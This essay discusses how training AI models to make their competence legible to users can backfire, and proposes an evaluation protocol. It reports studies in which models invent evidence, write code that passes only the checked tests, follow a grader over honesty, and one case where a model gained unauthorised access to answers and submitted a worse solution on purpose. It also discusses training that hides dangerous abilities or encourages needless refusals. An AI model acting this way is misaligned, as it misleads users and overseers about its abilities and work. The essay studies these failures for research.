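The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests evaluators thought of. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

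Later work found a similar pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which examined a shopping scenario among others, reported that training on human feedback made evaluators more satisfied but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

Wen and colleagues' results also support the argument for accurate belief. When they rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. But the researchers could reward correctness only because they had the right answers.

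A model might also learn to behave well only where its answers are checked. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the program that scores answers in training) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

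| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what the grader supposedly wanted. Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless questions of programming style. These figures don't describe any released model, and Højmark and colleagues did not study training for legibility. But they argue that a model which follows its grader may generalise badly where no grader is present. Such a model could describe its limits accurately on tasks the developer can check, but on other tasks describe them in whatever way sounds credible.

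Users would have trouble noticing if training used a wrong picture of them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed quiz questions with an AI that argued for either right or wrong answers. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. People who can't check the answers may judge an AI by other signs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites earlier research in which people responded more to the consistency of a model's answers than to their correctness.

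Developers can reduce the problem by paying experts to check a random sample of the difficult tasks, or by waiting for outcomes such as a tax office's decision. If the model can't distinguish the tasks that will be checked from the rest, training rewards accuracy on all of them. Neither method helps with questions that nobody can ever settle, such as what would have happened if a company had chosen a different strategy.

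### From legible to deceptive motion

The mathematics of legible motion can also produce deception. The legible planner looks for the path that makes an observer most confident of the real goal, R. Dragan replaces R with a decoy, D, and has the planner

maximise ∫ P(D | ξ(S→ξ(t))) dt.

The observer model stays the same. With only two goals, the probabilities of R and D add up to 1, so the motion that makes the decoy most convincing is also the least legible.

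In the earlier example of two objects, a hand reaching for the one on the right could first swing left through (−3, 4). The observer would then give the left-hand object a probability of 88%, the same as it gave the right-hand object when the hand took the legible path. Dragan also derived a path that suggests each goal in turn and one that keeps both equally likely. In an online test with 313 people, the path that first swings toward the wrong object fooled them most.

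She then had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before the robot did. After two rounds of direct reaches, the robot made a deceptive one. Average trust fell, but five of the 12 thought the robot had not meant to mislead them, and three of those five attributed its odd path to how its arm worked.

A developer could make the same substitution for competence. Replacing the model's actual results in the legibility error with "correct" on every task would train the model to oversell itself, and replacing them with "incorrect" on tasks that test a dangerous ability would train it to hide that ability. Users might not recognise either as deliberate. In Jones and colleagues' study, the always-wrong AI was following instructions to mislead participants, but they thought it was about equally likely to be making mistakes.

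This objection shows that someone could misuse the method, not that training for accurate belief is deceptive. Dragan points out that the same calculation lets a robot measure and avoid accidental deception in its motion. Outsiders usually can't see what a developer trained for, but those with access to the model can compare people's beliefs with its results.

### Failing to match expectations

Training can lower the legibility error by making people's beliefs about the model more accurate, or by changing the model's performance to match those beliefs. Suppose people think an assistant has a 10% chance of reading an old handwritten letter, but it can read it. The error is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the assistant reads the letter and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it fails or refuses. Training on this error alone would therefore teach the assistant not to read the letter.

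The obvious fix is to add a reward of 1 for success, as RLCR does for correct answers. On any single task, failure then never gets a higher reward than success, whatever people believe.

But success on one task also affects what people believe about others. In Vafa and colleagues' calculus example, a model can do multivariable problems but not single-variable ones. Suppose people give it a 50% chance on a multivariable problem, and a success raises their estimate for single-variable problems from 30% to 60%. With the added reward, the success scores 1 more than a failure would, but it adds 0.6² − 0.3² = 0.27 to the error on every single-variable problem. If four such problems count towards the score, the added error is 1.08, which outweighs the gain of 1, so the model scores higher by failing a problem it can solve.

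No study here has found a model doing this to make its abilities easier to predict. Højmark and colleagues cite a related case from Anthropic, which reported that Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

Developers might also encourage needless refusals by measuring only the share of advice that users accept. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, the advice was always sound, so users missed good advice whenever the adviser held back. Yet self-rated experts accepted a larger share of the advice it did give, so this measure would show an improvement for those users.

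A defender can reply that giving up some correct answers is sometimes worthwhile, as when a legal assistant refuses all tasks in a category because supervising them takes hours. In that case, the developer should choose the category openly and tell users about it. To find hidden losses, the developer can compare the trained model with the original on the same tasks. Briefly training the model further for correctness alone would also help, since an ability that returns almost immediately was probably never lost.

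### A sound test

To find out whether training has made a model's competence more legible, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the trained model with the original and with a copy that had the same amount of training for correctness alone.
2. Recruit people whose reactions played no part in building the listener, with separate groups of experts and novices. Assign each person to one model at random, without saying which.
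3. Choose tasks from subjects that training left out, including some that people wouldn't normally give to an AI.
4. Ask each person how likely the model is to do a new task correctly, both before and after they see a few of its other answers.
5. Have the person either rely on the model or do the task alone, with money at stake, and reveal the results only at the end.

Only half the participants should learn which sample answers were right, because Jones and colleagues found that this feedback changes what people learn. The answers should also be similar in length across the models, since longer explanations make people more confident without making them better judges.

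The comparison with an untrained model keeps researchers from crediting training with what people could have worked out anyway. Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading a model's internal activity, all useful in earlier tests, helped a predictor no more than reading the conversation did. Researchers should also report results separately for predictors of different skill, because explanations can help weak predictors and mislead strong ones.

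Researchers should score the accuracy of people's beliefs about a model separately from their trust in it. Suppose a model always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the other half. The table shows three sets of beliefs people might form about it.

| What people believe | Average belief | Legibility error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: 60% on every task | 60% | 0.22 |
| After one kind of training: 85% on every task | 85% | 0.23 |
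| After another kind: 90% on the first half, 40% on the second | 65% | 0.13 |

The first kind of training raises trust far more but makes people's beliefs slightly less accurate.

Trust ratings have misled researchers. In a test with law-school admission questions, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people gave the highest trust ratings when a language model explained the AI's answers, but they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy than human ones, but the advice made no difference to how they donated money. Low ratings don't guarantee caution either. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the always-wrong AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet after four wrong answers it still persuaded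 them 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about.

Training has worked if the model's legibility error is lower than that of both comparison models and the model can still do the tasks the original could. If the error falls for novices but rises for experts, the developer should report both results, not the average. The developer should also repeat the test with new participants after each major update, because both the model and its users will have changed.
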